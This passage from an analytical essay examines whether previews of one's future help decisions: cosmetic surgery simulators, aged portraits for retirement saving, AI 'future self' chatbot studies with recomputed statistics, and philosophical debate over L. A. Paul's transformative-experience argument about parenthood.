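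Even an honest clinic with unbiased software can end up with disappointed patients. Suppose it shows simulations to 200 people. By chance, half the pictures look somewhat better than what the clinic could achieve and half look somewhat worse. Of the 100 people who see a flattering picture, 80 book the operation, compared with 40 of the 100 who see an unflattering one. Two-thirds of the 120 people who have the operation get a worse result than they saw, because flattering pictures made people more likely to book. A clinic that notices which pictures lead to bookings has a reason to keep the settings that produce them.

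### How accurate are the simulators?

The best-documented errors depend on breast shape. Joshua Vorstenbosch and Avi Islur asked a panel of experts to compare breast enlargement simulations from a program called Crisalix with three-dimensional images of the actual results. According to Godden and colleagues' summary of the study, the simulations were too optimistic for women with drooping breasts, too pessimistic for women with tuberous breasts (an unusual shape with a narrow base), and most accurate for women whose breasts were symmetrical before surgery.

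An average accuracy score can hide such errors. If a simulator made one woman's result look ten points better than it turned out and another's ten points worse, its average error would be zero, though both women had seen a misleading picture. An overstated preview may lead a woman with drooping breasts to buy an operation that won't give her the result she saw, while an understated one may lead a woman with tuberous breasts to turn down an operation she would have liked.

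The Royal Marsden team found a related limit in different software, which worked poorly for patients with large breasts, a high body mass index or pronounced drooping. In one case it could not produce a simulation at all. Patients can at least see that kind of failure, but they cannot tell a flattering picture from an accurate one.

Simulations do not always look better than the real results. For noses, a panel that compared the two judged the real results to be better. The surgeons may have kept their simulations modest to avoid promising too much, or the panel may have preferred real faces to slightly artificial ones.

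Patients usually view these simulations positively. In a study of 38 women by de Runz and colleagues, 66% fully agreed six months after breast enlargement that the simulation had represented their result, and another 24% partly agreed. Almost all (97%) had found it useful. In *Assessment of Patient Satisfaction Using a New Augmented Reality Simulation Software*, women gave simulations from a program called Arbrea an average satisfaction score of 8.2 out of 10. Each simulation took about 90 seconds to make.

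These studies can all compare a picture with a result only for people who had the operation, so they leave out anyone who saw a discouraging picture and decided against surgery. A patient who has paid for surgery also has reasons to feel that it turned out as planned. The expert panel's judgment on drooping breasts is therefore more informative than a high satisfaction score, even though experts may notice differences that patients don't care about.

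### Does simulation leave patients more satisfied?

*Patient Perspective on Preoperative Simulation in Plastic Surgery*, a systematic review, concludes that breast surgery patients who saw a simulation were more satisfied than those who did not. It reports that satisfaction with the breasts rose from 35.1 to 75.0 out of 100 with simulation, and from 49.6 to 58.1 without it.

The starting scores make this comparison hard to interpret. Before surgery, patients in the simulation group were 14.5 points less satisfied than the others, so the two groups were different kinds of patient or were having different operations. People who start with a lower score also have more room to improve. The review counts tools ranging from specialised three-dimensional cameras to Photoshop as "simulation", and it covers both cancer and cosmetic surgery.

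Randomised trials, which avoid the problem of different starting points, are less encouraging. The Royal Marsden trial found no difference in satisfaction after a year. The American Society of Plastic Surgeons describes a study of 100 women having breast enlargement, which found that simulation did not improve outcomes. Only 23 of the women agreed to be randomised, and ten of them saw a simulation. Every woman who joined after the first few months chose simulation.

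That preference could mean that women benefit from simulation in ways the questionnaires don't measure, such as a calmer wait before surgery or an easier conversation with the surgeon. It also puts pressure on clinics, because a surgeon who doubts the value of simulation may have to offer it or lose patients to a competitor who offers it.

### Generative pictures

The simulators in these studies mostly use fixed rules for how an implant or a lift changes a body, but generative software can be much less constrained. A general-purpose image editor, such as the one that aged young people's faces in the future-self study, will draw any nose a patient describes, whether or not a surgeon could build it from her cartilage and skin. Such a picture is useful for explaining what she wants, but it is not evidence that surgery could achieve it.

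Generative methods can be tied more closely to real results. Montenegro and colleagues constrain their network with asymmetries measured in women who had the operation, and their test images included fair and poor results as well as good ones. INESC TEC is also developing three-dimensional models of the torso to make the predictions more realistic. Greater realism would make the remaining errors harder to notice, so it would be more important to check the predictions against later photographs of the same women. A cosmetic clinic could do this easily because it already photographs patients before and after surgery, and it could then tell a new patient how far its pictures had been from the results for people with her body type.

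### Rules on cosmetic images

Rules on cosmetic surgery pictures mostly date from a time when the typical problem was misleading advertisements. German law bans advertisements that compare a patient's appearance before and after plastic surgery that has no medical purpose. In 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied the ban to injections that reshape the nose or chin. The ban covers even honest photographs, on the theory that they tempt people into unnecessary risks. But it concerns advertising. A simulation that a surgeon makes for one patient during a consultation has a different function, since it can reveal that she wants something the operation can't provide.

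The UK's General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, issued guidance on cosmetic procedures in 2016 that applies to consultations as well as advertisements. Doctors must not mislead patients about likely results or falsely imply that a result is guaranteed. They must give patients enough time and information to decide, and must not use promotional tactics that could encourage an ill-considered decision. A surgeon would arguably break the rule against misleading patients by showing a woman with drooping breasts a simulation without comment, knowing that the simulator overstates results for women like her. But the guidance does not require surgeons to find out how accurate their simulators are.

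Product regulation could fill part of that gap. CORDIS reports that the CINDERELLA team intends to have its app certified as a medical device before putting it on the European market, which would require evidence that the app is safe and works as intended. A general-purpose image editor has no medical purpose and does not need this certification, so a clinic that used one to preview nose surgery would be relying on software that nobody had assessed for that use. General consumer law also prohibits clinics from using misleading sales practices.

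## Conversations with an AI version of one's future self

Someone who talks to an AI version of herself at 50 may have to wait decades to find out how accurate it was, whereas researchers can check a surgical preview after a year. Researchers have therefore studied the immediate effects of these conversations, especially on future self-continuity, which is how connected and similar a person feels to her future self.

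The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the example of a boy who starts smoking although he knows he may suffer greatly for it fifty years later. The boy doesn't identify with his future self and regards him much as he regards other people. For anyone who feels this way about their older self, paying into a pension is like giving money to a stranger.

### Aged portraits and retirement saving

In *Increasing Saving Behavior Through Age-Progressed Renderings of the Future Self*, Hershfield, Goldstein and colleagues (2011) tested whether a picture could make people care more about their older selves. In the first of four experiments, participants wore virtual reality headsets and looked into a virtual mirror. Some saw a digital model of their present face, and others saw one aged to about 70, with grey hair. They then divided an imaginary $1,000 between a retirement fund, a checking account, a gift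 for someone special and an extravagant occasion.

In all four experiments, people who saw their older selves were more willing to wait for money. According to NYU Stern, the business school where Hershfield then worked, working-age adults who saw aged pictures were willing to put about 33% more of their pay into retirement accounts than a control group. In an online experiment, people were willing to put about twice as much into long-term savings. But the Money and Pensions Service's *Increasing saving with 'future-self' computer aged photos* points out that these were experimental tasks rather than real-world saving.

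Hershfield's team suggested several reasons why a picture might affect people more than their own imagination does. An imagined older self is vague and uncertain, while a picture is definite, and people may trust a computer's forecast more than their own guess. In a preview of a career, that definiteness would hide the uncertainty that the viewer needs to keep in mind.

Robalino, Fishbane and colleagues (2023), in *Saving for retirement*, report a much larger test with real money. It covered all 48,853 of a Mexican pension fund manager's clients who used a particular savings app. For a month in 2018, half received messages inviting them to take a selfie and meet their future self. Software aged the selfie by about 20 years and displayed it above a question about how much they wanted to save so that the person in the picture could live well. The other half received ordinary reminders to save.

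Of the people invited, 28% took a selfie and 412 (1.7%) made a one-off contribution, compared with 355 (1.5%) of those who received ordinary reminders. Since 412 is 16% more than 355, this appears to be the source of the 16% increase among bank customers that Albrecht and colleagues cite. That figure is a relative increase across everyone invited, most of whom never saw an aged face. The invitations produced 57 extra contributors, or about one for every 430 people invited.

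Even this small effect is uncertain. Before the trial, the researchers registered two main outcomes, signing up for regular deposits and making any voluntary contribution. The invitations had no reliable effect on either. The researchers added one-off contributions as an outcome later, and the difference is only just statistically significant (p ≈ 0.04). Robalino and colleagues advise caution because they analysed so many outcomes.

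They also calculate that the method could generate about 470 pesos of savings for each peso spent. That projection is for 2.2 million users and excludes the cost of developing the software and sending text messages, although text messages prompted 40% of first visits to the selfie page. In the trial, the invited group saved about 589,000 pesos more than the other group, and the software and text messages cost about 222,000 pesos, a return of about 2.6 pesos per peso spent. That is still good value if the effect is real.

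The trial can't show why people saved more. The aged face may have made them care about their old age, or an odd message about meeting their future self may have got more attention than a routine reminder.

### How Future You invents a life

Future You, the first of the conversational systems, adds a life story to the aged face. A user writes about a low point, a turning point and something she is proud of, and about her hopes for life at 60 (*Future You*, 2024). Her answers go into a template that describes her as "a successful" member of her chosen profession who can "give definitive advice". The language model GPT-3.5 then answers a series of probing questions about each topic, and the software combines the model's answers into a backstory, which the designers call a future memory.

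A user who hopes to teach biology will always meet a future self who is a successful biology teacher, because the designers wrote success into the template. The model also produces its answers in parallel to save time, so it may describe her career without reference to what it writes about her family.

The designers asked the character to mention that the future might differ from what the user expects. They then asked it to tell the happiest stories about its family and describe how its life project had deeply affected other people.

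In Popular Science's *I spoke to a 60-year-old AI version of myself*, a reporter describes a mostly generic conversation with a future self whose life had turned out "pretty great". When the reporter asked about its biggest regrets, the chatbot replied that it had neglected its mother to finish its first book, and that she had died unexpectedly before the book came out.

A language model asked for an ambitious writer's regret will probably come up with a neglected relative, since many stories about ambition contain one. The reporter might reasonably take this as a reminder to phone home more often. But the death has no more basis in evidence than the happy stories do, and someone whose mother was already ill might find the story hard to forget.

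Peggy Yin, one of the designers, gives a sensible reply to such worries in The Harvard Crimson's *Seeing Your Future Self with Future You AI* (2024). Yin says the system presents "one of many possibilities" and that the team encourages people to change an answer and see what happens to the simulation. A user who did this would quickly learn how much of the story depends on what she typed, but she could also keep changing her answers until she got a story she liked.

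According to the project's web page, Future You can't predict specific details of a user's life but aims for a "vivid and realistic picture" of what that life could be like. The page lists more than 60,000 users to date.

### What the 344-person study measured

The researchers recruited 400 people aged 18 to 30 and analysed data from 344. One group talked to their future selves for 10 to 30 minutes. One control group talked to a general-purpose chatbot, another answered the questions about their lives without meeting a future self, and a third only filled in the surveys that everyone completed at the start and end. The table shows how much answers changed on seven-point scales.

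| Average change in | Future You (73 people) | General chatbot (103) | Life questions only (76) | Surveys only (92) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | −0.68 | −0.12 | −0.04 | +0.21 |
| Feeling unmotivated | −0.77 | −0.58 | −0.14 | +0.15 |
| Future self-continuity | +0.42 | +0.06 | +0.22 | 0.00 |
| Optimism | +0.24 | +0.26 | +0.14 | +0.09 |
| Consideration of future consequences | −0.01 | +0.09 | +0.19 | +0.04 |

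Future self-continuity rose more in the Future You group than in any other. People who only answered questions about their lives showed about half that rise, so writing about one's hopes may account for much of it. Anxiety fell more in the Future You group than among people who only answered the life questions or the surveys. The difference in anxiety between Future You and the general chatbot was just short of significance (p = 0.059), and the two chatbots had similar results for motivation.

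The system did not make people more optimistic or more inclined to consider the consequences of their actions. The second result is awkward for a tool meant to encourage long-term thinking, though one conversation may not be enough to change such a habit.

If the researchers assigned about 100 people to each group, the final group sizes imply that nearly all the exclusions came from the two groups that had to write about their lives. People excluded from those groups for failing attention checks or having technical problems may have been less patient or less comfortable with the task than those who remained. The Future You group is therefore easier to compare with the life-questions group than with the other two. The reported test for anxiety is also inconsistent with the sample size, since its degrees of freedom imply 380 participants rather than 344.

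The researchers did not measure decisions or behaviour, or follow up with participants. A lower anxiety score is welcome, but it doesn't show that a person understands her future better. A young person who has just heard from a simulated version of herself as a successful 60-year-old may worry less whether or not her plans are sound.

Future self-continuity has a similar weakness as a measure of success. Part of the questionnaire measures how vividly people can imagine their future selves, and anyone who has just seen and questioned a simulated one will probably score higher. People with high future self-continuity tend to save more and do better in their studies, but those findings concern their connection to the person they will become. A user of Future You may come to feel connected to someone they will never become, such as a biology teacher.

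### Text, voice and video

In December 2025, Albrecht and colleagues compared three versions of a newer system, which used the language model Claude 4. They divided 92 people, aged 18 to 40, into four groups of 23. Three groups talked to AI versions of their future selves, one by text, one through a cloned voice, and one with a talking video portrait. The control group talked to a chatbot with a neutral voice and face.

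All three versions raised future self-continuity more than the control chatbot did, by 0.60 points for text, 0.76 for voice and 0.74 for video. The differences between the three were not significant. Video raised the vividness of the future self slightly more than text did, but people who used text rated the realism of the experience at least as highly, averaging 5.71 out of 7 compared with 5.41 for video. This fits the earlier finding that pictures have no special advantage over words, though groups of 23 are too small to rule out a moderate difference.

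The earlier effect on anxiety did not recur. After the researchers adjusted for people's starting scores and for the number of tests, no version reliably beat the control chatbot on anxiety, motivation or hope. The study had a less than even chance of detecting an effect as large as the 344-person study suggests, so it fails to confirm the earlier result but doesn't refute it.

People who found their future self more persuasive also gained more future self-continuity (a correlation of 0.39). Albrecht's team concludes that how compelling a conversation feels matters more than its format. The correlation can't establish this, because someone who already likes the idea of meeting her future self may both find it persuasive and feel closer to it. The team's claim that the choice of language model matters more than format has even less support, because it rests on another language model's scores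 of conversations with five simulated participants.

The format affected what people talked about. In text conversations, 52.6% of messages were about careers and business advice. Voice and video conversations included more reflection on life and happiness. A designer who wants to help people with career choices might therefore do better with plain text, which is also cheaper.

The same group has also tested several future selves at once. In *Possible You* (2025), Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues assigned 209 people aged 18 to 24 to see either one possible career or six. Some saw their own portrait with a first-person story, while others saw the careers described in impersonal language. A control group explored real occupations on the US Bureau of Labor Statistics website. People who saw six careers gained more future self-continuity than the control group, but those who saw one did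 not reliably do so. The analysis combined the personal and impersonal versions, so the gain can't be credited to people seeing their own faces.

Possible You used some labour-market data in its stories, and each story included how to get into the job and a challenging part of it, which is an improvement over a template that guarantees success. The website was also a good choice of control, because it offers facts that a career story may lack. However, the researchers asked participants about confidence, commitment and hope, but not what they had learned. Participants who found their stories more realistic were more committed to a career, but a story about becoming an astronaut can feel authentic to someone with almost no chance of becoming one.

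### The life-paths trial

Unlike the earlier studies, Poonsiriwong and colleagues asked whether future selves change what people intend to do. Each of their 192 participants named an important decision for the coming year, gave two options and said which one they were leaning towards. Most of the decisions concerned education, careers or where to live. One participant was choosing between medical school and full-time currency trading, and another between law school and starting a family. At the start, 107 people leaned towards their first option (A), 77 towards their second (B) and 8 towards something else.

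The researchers then assigned them at random to five groups.

| Group | People | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 37 | Thought about the decision alone |
| Option A | 38 | Talked to a future self who had chosen A |
| Option B | 39 | Talked to a future self who had chosen B |
| Both options | 38 | Talked to both, in whichever order they liked |
| Three options | 40 | Talked to both, and to a third who had chosen an option the software invented |

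The language model invented the third option by identifying what kind of decision the person faced and suggesting an alternative that suited her stated hopes. Someone who loved teaching and was torn between medicine and engineering might talk to a future self who was a professor of bioengineering.

After the conversations, which lasted at least seven minutes, everyone chose again. In the group that talked with future selves for both options, 34.2% switched to A or B, compared with 10.8% of the control group. In the three-option group, 20.0% chose the option the software had generated, while 2.7% of the control group chose something other than their own two options. Among participants who talked only with a future self for A, 18.4% switched to A, compared with 8.1% of the control group, and 15.4% of those who talked only with a future self for B switched to B.

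People did not feel better prepared than if they had thought alone. Future self-continuity rose by 0.36 points in both the control group and the option A group, and by 0.32 to 0.51 points in the others. The option B group also reported less decisional conflict and a stronger sense of agency (control over their own actions and the results). But the five groups did not differ reliably in how much any of these three measures changed.

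### Checking the statistics

The percentages correspond to small numbers of people. The 34.2% is 13 people out of 38, and the 10.8% is 4 out of 37. Poonsiriwong's team compared such counts with Fisher's exact test, which takes the total number of switchers as given. Here 17 of 75 people switched. If the avatars made no difference, the probability that chance alone would put 13 or more of these 17 in the avatar group is

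p = Σ C(38, k) × C(37, 17 − k) / C(75, 17), for k from 13 to 17

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. The answer is 0.015, as the researchers report. This is a one-sided test, because it counts only results in which the avatar group switched more. The usual two-sided test also counts equally unlikely results in which the control group switched more, and it gives 0.026.

A one-sided test is reasonable if researchers commit beforehand to ignoring an effect in the other direction. Poonsiriwong and colleagues say only that they used Fisher's exact tests. The table shows all five comparisons, recalculated from the counts that their percentages imply.

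| Comparison with the control group | Counts | Reported p | One-sided p | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to A after meeting A | 7 of 38, 3 of 37 | 0.068 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Switched to B after meeting B | 6 of 39, 1 of 37 | 0.054 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Switched to A or B after meeting both | 13 of 38, 4 of 37 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Switched to B after meeting both | 5 of 38, 1 of 37 | 0.061 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
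| Chose a third option after meeting all three | 8 of 40, 1 of 37 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.030 |

The two headline results still pass the usual threshold of 0.05, but only narrowly. If one more person in the control group had switched, the two-sided p-value for meeting both future selves would have been 0.057. One more control participant choosing a third option would have raised the last figure to 0.089. A standard correction for five comparisons would require each p-value to be below 0.01, and none of them is.

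The evidence that a single future self steers people towards its own option is weak. For option A, a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 31% of the time. For option B, the researchers give the control group's rate as 5.3% in one place and 2.7% in another. The table uses 2.7%, which is more favourable to their conclusion and is the only figure that fits the control group's total of four switchers.

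The researchers may have reached the reported figure of 0.068 by leaving out people who already leaned towards A and so could not switch to it. But if the two groups started with the same mix of leanings as the whole sample, leaving those people out still gives a one-tailed p-value of about 0.15. The paper's abstract nevertheless states that one-sided avatars "significantly increased" shifts towards the option they presented.

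The group that met both future selves also casts doubt on the idea that meeting a contented version of oneself who chose A draws people to A. If it did, also meeting a contented version who chose B should partly cancel the effect. Yet 8 of 38 people switched to A after meeting both, compared with 7 of 38 who met only A. The conversations may have weakened people's first preference without steering them toward a particular option, or the groups may have been too small to show the effect.

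This evidence does not show that one-sided previews are harmless. The trial's best estimate is that talking with a single future self roughly doubles the rate at which people switch to the option it represents, and other research on vivid messages makes some effect plausible. A convincing test would need groups several times as large.

### Is more switching better?

Poonsiriwong and colleagues interpret the switching after both previews as a sign that people engaged more with their decision. UCLA Anderson Review's *As AI Advances, Tools to Connect to Your Future Self* similarly suggests that seeing both futures helped participants evaluate trade-offs. That may be true for some of them. Someone who had never pictured herself at 50 in either career might notice something important in the conversation and have good reason to change her mind.

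But people can also switch because of random differences between the stories. In an invented example, 100 people each prefer one option to the other by 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Software writes each person a story about each option. Some stories happen to be more appealing than others, which shifts the appeal of each option by an amount with a standard deviation of 7 points. The gap between the options then shifts with a standard deviation of √2 × 7, or about 10 points. This reverses the preference of about 31 of the 100 people, although the stories contained no information about either option.

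The trial's switching rate can't distinguish this from careful thought. In the researchers' statistical model, people who changed their choice reported a weaker intention to follow through than people who didn't, which counts slightly against careful thought. Poonsiriwong's team thinks the switchers had recognised a better option but not yet committed to it. But the switchers may equally have been undecided people temporarily swayed by a pleasant conversation.

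All the future selves described good lives, so participants never heard from a version of themselves who regretted the choice. The researchers told the avatars not to recommend an option, according to UCLA Anderson Review, but an older self who says she is happy with her career is in effect recommending it. Participants gave their highest ratings to what the avatar said about its achievements and overall satisfaction, for which the software had the least evidence, and lower ratings to its appearance.

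The control group makes the effect of the avatars hard to isolate. Its members thought about the decision as they usually would and clicked a button when they were ready, so some may have spent much less than seven minutes on it. The avatar groups got a preview, a conversation and the novelty of seeing themselves aged, and any of these could have prompted them to reconsider.

The result for the invented option has a more basic problem. The software suggested a specific new career to people in the three-option group, but Science News reports that the control group was only asked whether they would choose a path they had not previously considered. Just reading the suggestion "professor of bioengineering" might have persuaded many of the same people. To measure what the avatar adds, researchers would need a group that receives the suggestion in one sentence, without an avatar.

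A good suggestion can be valuable however it arrives. People often treat a decision as a choice between two options when there are others, and eight people in the trial chose an option they hadn't listed. The trial doesn't show whether those options were good for them. It recorded only people's stated choices, immediately afterwards, so it also doesn't show how many of the eight took even a first step towards their new plan.

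### Objections and replies

Simon van Baal, a decision scientist at the University of Leeds, told Science News that the invented option might reflect a person's deeper desires or might manipulate her into a bad path. He pointed to marketing research in which companies use shiny, new options to lure people away from better ones. Pat Pataranutaporn, who worked on the trial, sees the same result as evidence that people can imagine futures they would not have thought of themselves. The result shows that AI can widen a choice, but it doesn't resolve van Baal's concern about whether the wider choice is better.

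Van Baal also wished that the control group had talked to a real person, as people facing a hard decision usually do. That would be a tougher test of the AI, because a friend or careers adviser can also suggest a third option, and a 50-year-old doctor can describe a life she has lived. Adrian Camilleri, a behavioural scientist at the University of Technology Sydney, counters that people who consult like-minded friends probably won't hear about all the possibilities, and that AI can offer unusual or contrary advice.

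In Camilleri's preliminary research, a chatbot advised hypothetical people on higher incomes to dream big and think long-term, but advised those on lower incomes to take fewer risks and put stability first. Some of that advice may be sensible, since a failed gamble does more harm to a poorer person. But if a system that generates possible futures did the same, it might never show a poorer student a future in which she is a professor.

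Anne Wilson, a social psychologist at Wilfrid Laurier University, distinguishes between chatbots that help people envision attainable goals and those that reinforce unattainable fantasies. She adds that AI tools are known to "blow a lot of smoke". The researchers showed only positive futures to avoid causing distress, but this doesn't address Wilson's concern, because a flattering preview can cause distress later if someone gives up a secure job for a life they were never likely to have. Pataranutaporn acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether people stick with their new choices. Ruth Chang's objection, that more information can't settle a truly hard choice, would apply even to an accurate preview.

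### Four design principles

Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose four principles to protect users' autonomy, and each would improve on a system without it.

One safeguard is to present several future selves by default and warn users when a system shows only one. Even so, two equally positive previews can still favour the riskier option. The researchers claim that balanced presentation produces no directional bias, but their evidence doesn't establish this, because a trial this small could easily miss such a bias.

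The second is to make clear that the future self is a simulation, with a notice such as "This is one possible future, not a prediction", visual cues and periodic reminders. In the trial, however, the avatar introduced itself by saying "I'm you from 30 years in the future" and offered to explain how things had turned out. This contradicts such a notice, and the Royal Marsden patients were very confident in their simulations despite a similar warning. It would be more consistent for the avatar itself to say that software made up its life story, and to repeat this whenever someone asks about a specific event.

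Under the third principle, users could flag inaccuracies, edit the story or ask for a new one. This works well for errors about the present, such as whether a user likes teaching, but less well for the future, because she can't tell which details are unrealistic and may correct only the ones she dislikes.

The fourth is to design avatars as partners in reflection rather than advisers. The researchers support this with their finding that people who began with a stronger sense of agency were more likely to change their choice, though the association did not reach the usual level of significance (p = 0.062). In the same model, people who switched reported a lower sense of agency afterwards than those who didn't (p = 0.014), so designers should be cautious about treating a change of mind as a sign of empowerment.

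Commercial interests make these safeguards more important. Two of the life-paths researchers, Monchai Lertsutthiwong and Kavin Winson, work at KASIKORN Labs, part of KBTG, the technology group of the Thai bank Kasikornbank. KBTG also supports Future You. A bank could profit from a future self that praised a particular investment, a danger the researchers acknowledge. Neither study promoted a financial product, and the affiliation is not evidence that anyone altered the results.

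The research also comes from a small group of researchers. Hershfield co-authored the papers on the 2011 experiments, the Mexican trial, both Future You studies, Possible You and the life-paths trial. An independent team with no stake in the software could repeat the life-paths trial with a human adviser as the comparison, then contact participants a year later to find out what they had done.

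## Having a child: can a preview show what a life-changing choice is like?

One participant in the life-paths trial was choosing between law school and starting a family. If the philosopher L. A. Paul is right, no preview could have shown that person what having a child would be worth. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), Paul argues that people can't rationally choose whether to have a child based on what they think it would be like. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul applies the argument to other choices, including careers and cochlear implants.

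### Paul's argument

Paul starts from a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She knows every scientific fact about colour, but she learns what red looks like only when she leaves and sees something red. Until then, Paul adds, she can't know whether red will delight or frighten her, or how strongly.

Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person what it is like and she could not have learned this any other way, and personally transformative if it changes what she cares about most. Tasting Vegemite, a salty Australian spread, teaches people a new taste but rarely changes what they care about most. Paul thinks having a first child is usually transformative in both ways.

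The argument about parenthood has five steps:

1. Nobody can know what it is like to have a child of her own until she has one.
2. When people decide in the ordinary way, the value of having a child depends mainly on what it will be like for them.
3. A childless person therefore can't know that value, even roughly.
4. To choose rationally in this way, she needs at least a rough value for each outcome.
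5. She therefore can't rationally choose in this way, whether she decides for or against.

Someone deciding whether to have a child is missing u(o), the value of the outcome, from the formula for expected utility. Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, calls this "a hole where we'd normally plug in the value". More cautious decision rules need the same term. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant can order the plain steak because bad steak is better than bad seafood, but she can compare them only because she has eaten similar dishes before.

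Paul criticizes the person who decides whether to have a child by picturing herself as a mother and going by how the picture makes her feel. A preview of parenthood would encourage her to decide this way. Paul does not conclude that having children is a mistake. People can have good reasons that don't depend on what it will be like, such as moral ones, and in the past many wanted an heir or help on the farm.

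### Is a partial likeness enough?

Several critics deny that parenthood is as unknowable as red is to Mary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes Elizabeth Harman's argument that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling has some evidence of what being a parent is like. Sharadin (2015) argues that reasonable expectations are enough for a rational choice. Many childless people already know what it is like to be short of sleep and money, for example. Amy Kind thinks a person with a good imagination can start from babysitting and gradually work up to imagining parenthood.

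Paul replies that looking after other people's children is too different from having one's own, partly because pregnancy, birth and caring for a newborn cause hormonal changes that babysitting does not. If Harman did know what to expect, Paul says, then Harman had already gone through the transforming experience. This reply preserves the definition but weakens the conclusion, because it implies that some childless people can choose rationally in the ordinary way.

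The critics' argument also doesn't require past experience to match the new one completely. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) point out that someone who has hated every intensely salty food has good reason to expect to dislike Vegemite. Similarly, a childless kindergarten teacher who loves being around children and doesn't mind the unpleasant tasks has some reason to expect to enjoy parenthood.

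A preview could add to such partial knowledge, but it may add some parts much more easily than others. Paul mentions in a footnote that some programmes give teenagers dolls that need constant attention and wake them three times a night, to convince them that they aren't ready for a baby. The doll is a crude preview that reproduces the broken sleep but not the love that leads many parents to put up with it. A preview made only of familiar parts could therefore make parenthood look worse than it is, even if every part were accurate. An AI-generated video of a laughing toddler with the viewer's eyes would show a child she will never have, and would probably make parenthood look better than it is.

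### Learning the value from other people

Dougherty and colleagues' main objection is that people can know an experience's value without knowing what it is like. They imagine a funfair with a "Mystery Closet". Nobody can say what the experience inside is like, but all of the thousands of customers who have tried it valued it greatly. Mary, who hasn't tried it, therefore has excellent evidence that she would value it too. Similarly, people who have never been tortured know enough to avoid it.

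Even mixed testimony can guide a choice. If half of those who try durian, a strong-smelling fruit, quite like it and half find it slightly nauseating, Mary can give each outcome a 50% chance and decide whether to take the risk. Behaviour is also evidence. Anyone can see that a dog racing around a beach is enjoying itself, even though nobody knows what it is like to be a dog.

According to Dougherty and colleagues, Paul accepted in correspondence that relying on testimony can be rational in cases like the closet and the durian. But Paul maintains that big life choices are different because people's reactions to them vary so widely. Dougherty and colleagues agree that this makes testimony harder to use, but they think the difficulty is ordinary uncertainty about which experience one will have, which decision theory is designed to handle. The evidence that strangers' ratings can improve predictions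 of enjoyment supports their view, though it is much easier to predict how a five-minute date will feel than how having a child will.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah Moss defends Paul by arguing that it is hard to choose a comparison group. Suppose 50% of people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who might decline an epidural can't simply take 50% as her own chance. She may also belong to some other exceptional group without realising it.

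Paul's other reply concerns authenticity. In 2015 Paul judged that the research on parents' happiness was mixed but on balance gave no reason to expect children to make people happier. Someone who decided on this research alone would therefore remain childless. Paul thinks it would be bizarre for Sally, who has always believed that a child would make her happy, to give up the idea because of a survey.

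But the averages don't give Sally a reason to do that. Suppose that 60 of every 100 people would have a life worth 70 points with children and 60 without, and that the figures are reversed for the other 40. If everyone chose the life that suited them, parents and non-parents would both average 70. A survey would find no difference, although each person would have lost ten points by choosing the other way. Sally needs to know whether people who wanted children as much as she does were later glad to have them. A survey that measured this would help her interpret her desire as evidence of whether she would be glad too.

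An AI system could search for people like Sally more thoroughly than she could. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) considers a proposed tool that would predict a patient's preferences from data about similar people and from the patient's own emails and posts. For a decision about parenthood, it might count how often someone watches baby videos. Villiger objects that the tool would have to rely on either how other people valued parenthood or the user's own values about other things.

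This describes the tool fairly, but it doesn't show that following an accurate prediction would be irrational or inauthentic. Dougherty and colleagues suggest that an authentic choice has to aim at satisfying one's own preferences, and that evidence about how to satisfy them can come from anywhere. Showing that the tool is accurate is a harder problem, and would require following many users for years after their decisions.

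### Whose values should count?

A second problem is that parenthood may change a woman's values. This problem remains even if we can predict perfectly how much she would value being a parent. In one of Villiger's examples, a person who used to love parties comes to prefer a game night at home with the family. Before the change, that person might have found a film of the game night dull.

Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, proposes to reformulate decision theory to meet Paul's challenges. The idea is to treat a person's future values as one more thing that she is uncertain about, and to estimate them from how other people's values changed. In later work, Pettigrew adds a way to combine the values of a person's past, present and future selves. A simplified version, which leaves out past selves, is

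value(a) = Σ p(o|a) × [w × u_now(o) + (1 − w) × u_later(o)]

where w is the weight that the person gives to her present values. Each outcome o includes the values that she will have by then.

Suppose that remaining childless is worth 60 to a woman, both now and later. Having a child is worth 40 to her now. If she has one, there is an 80% chance that she will come to value parenthood at 80 and a 20% chance that she will value it at 30, an average of 70. If w is the weight she gives her present values and 1 − w is the weight she gives her later ones, having a child scores 40w + 70(1 − w), or 70 − 30w. This is more than 60 only if w is less than one-third, so if she weights her present and later values equally, she should remain childless.

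She can't learn from any preview what w should be. Villiger makes the same point about AI in general, since the right weight is a moral or philosophical question on which philosophers disagree. A preview could still influence the weight she chooses, because an older self who speaks warmly about her children presents the later values vividly, while no one in the preview speaks for the present ones.

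Paul objects that Pettigrew's method treats a person's future selves like separate people whose interests she has to balance, when she ought to be able to see them as herself. Paul also doubts that the two sets of values can share a scale. If a set of utilities u describes someone's preferences, then so does a × u + b for any positive a, so comparing a parent's score of 80 with a non-parent's 40 means little until something puts them on a common scale. Pettigrew has proposed a way to do this, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the success of such comparisons as an open question. The objection about scales is more serious, because people already balance present and future interests when they save for retirement, but they can't do this well without a way to compare those interests.

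### Choosing in order to find out

Paul also offers a way to choose rationally. According to Chang's summary in *Transformative Choices* (2015), the prospective parent should ask whether she wants to learn what having a child is like, rather than how good it would be. She can put a value on that discovery without knowing what she will discover. Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience* quotes Paul as writing that even choices that bring hardship "are not without revelation".

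Curiosity about what something is like is a good reason to try Vegemite, because little is at stake. It seems a poor main reason to have a child, who will have interests of her own and whose parents can't undo the choice if they are disappointed. People who remain childless also find out what that life is like, so curiosity alone may not favour either option.

On Paul's proposal, a preview would only need to help someone decide whether she wants to find out what having a child is like, for example by showing how differently parents describe what they learned. If it somehow conveyed the experience itself, she would have less left to discover and so less of this reason to have a child.

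### What an ideal preview would have to do

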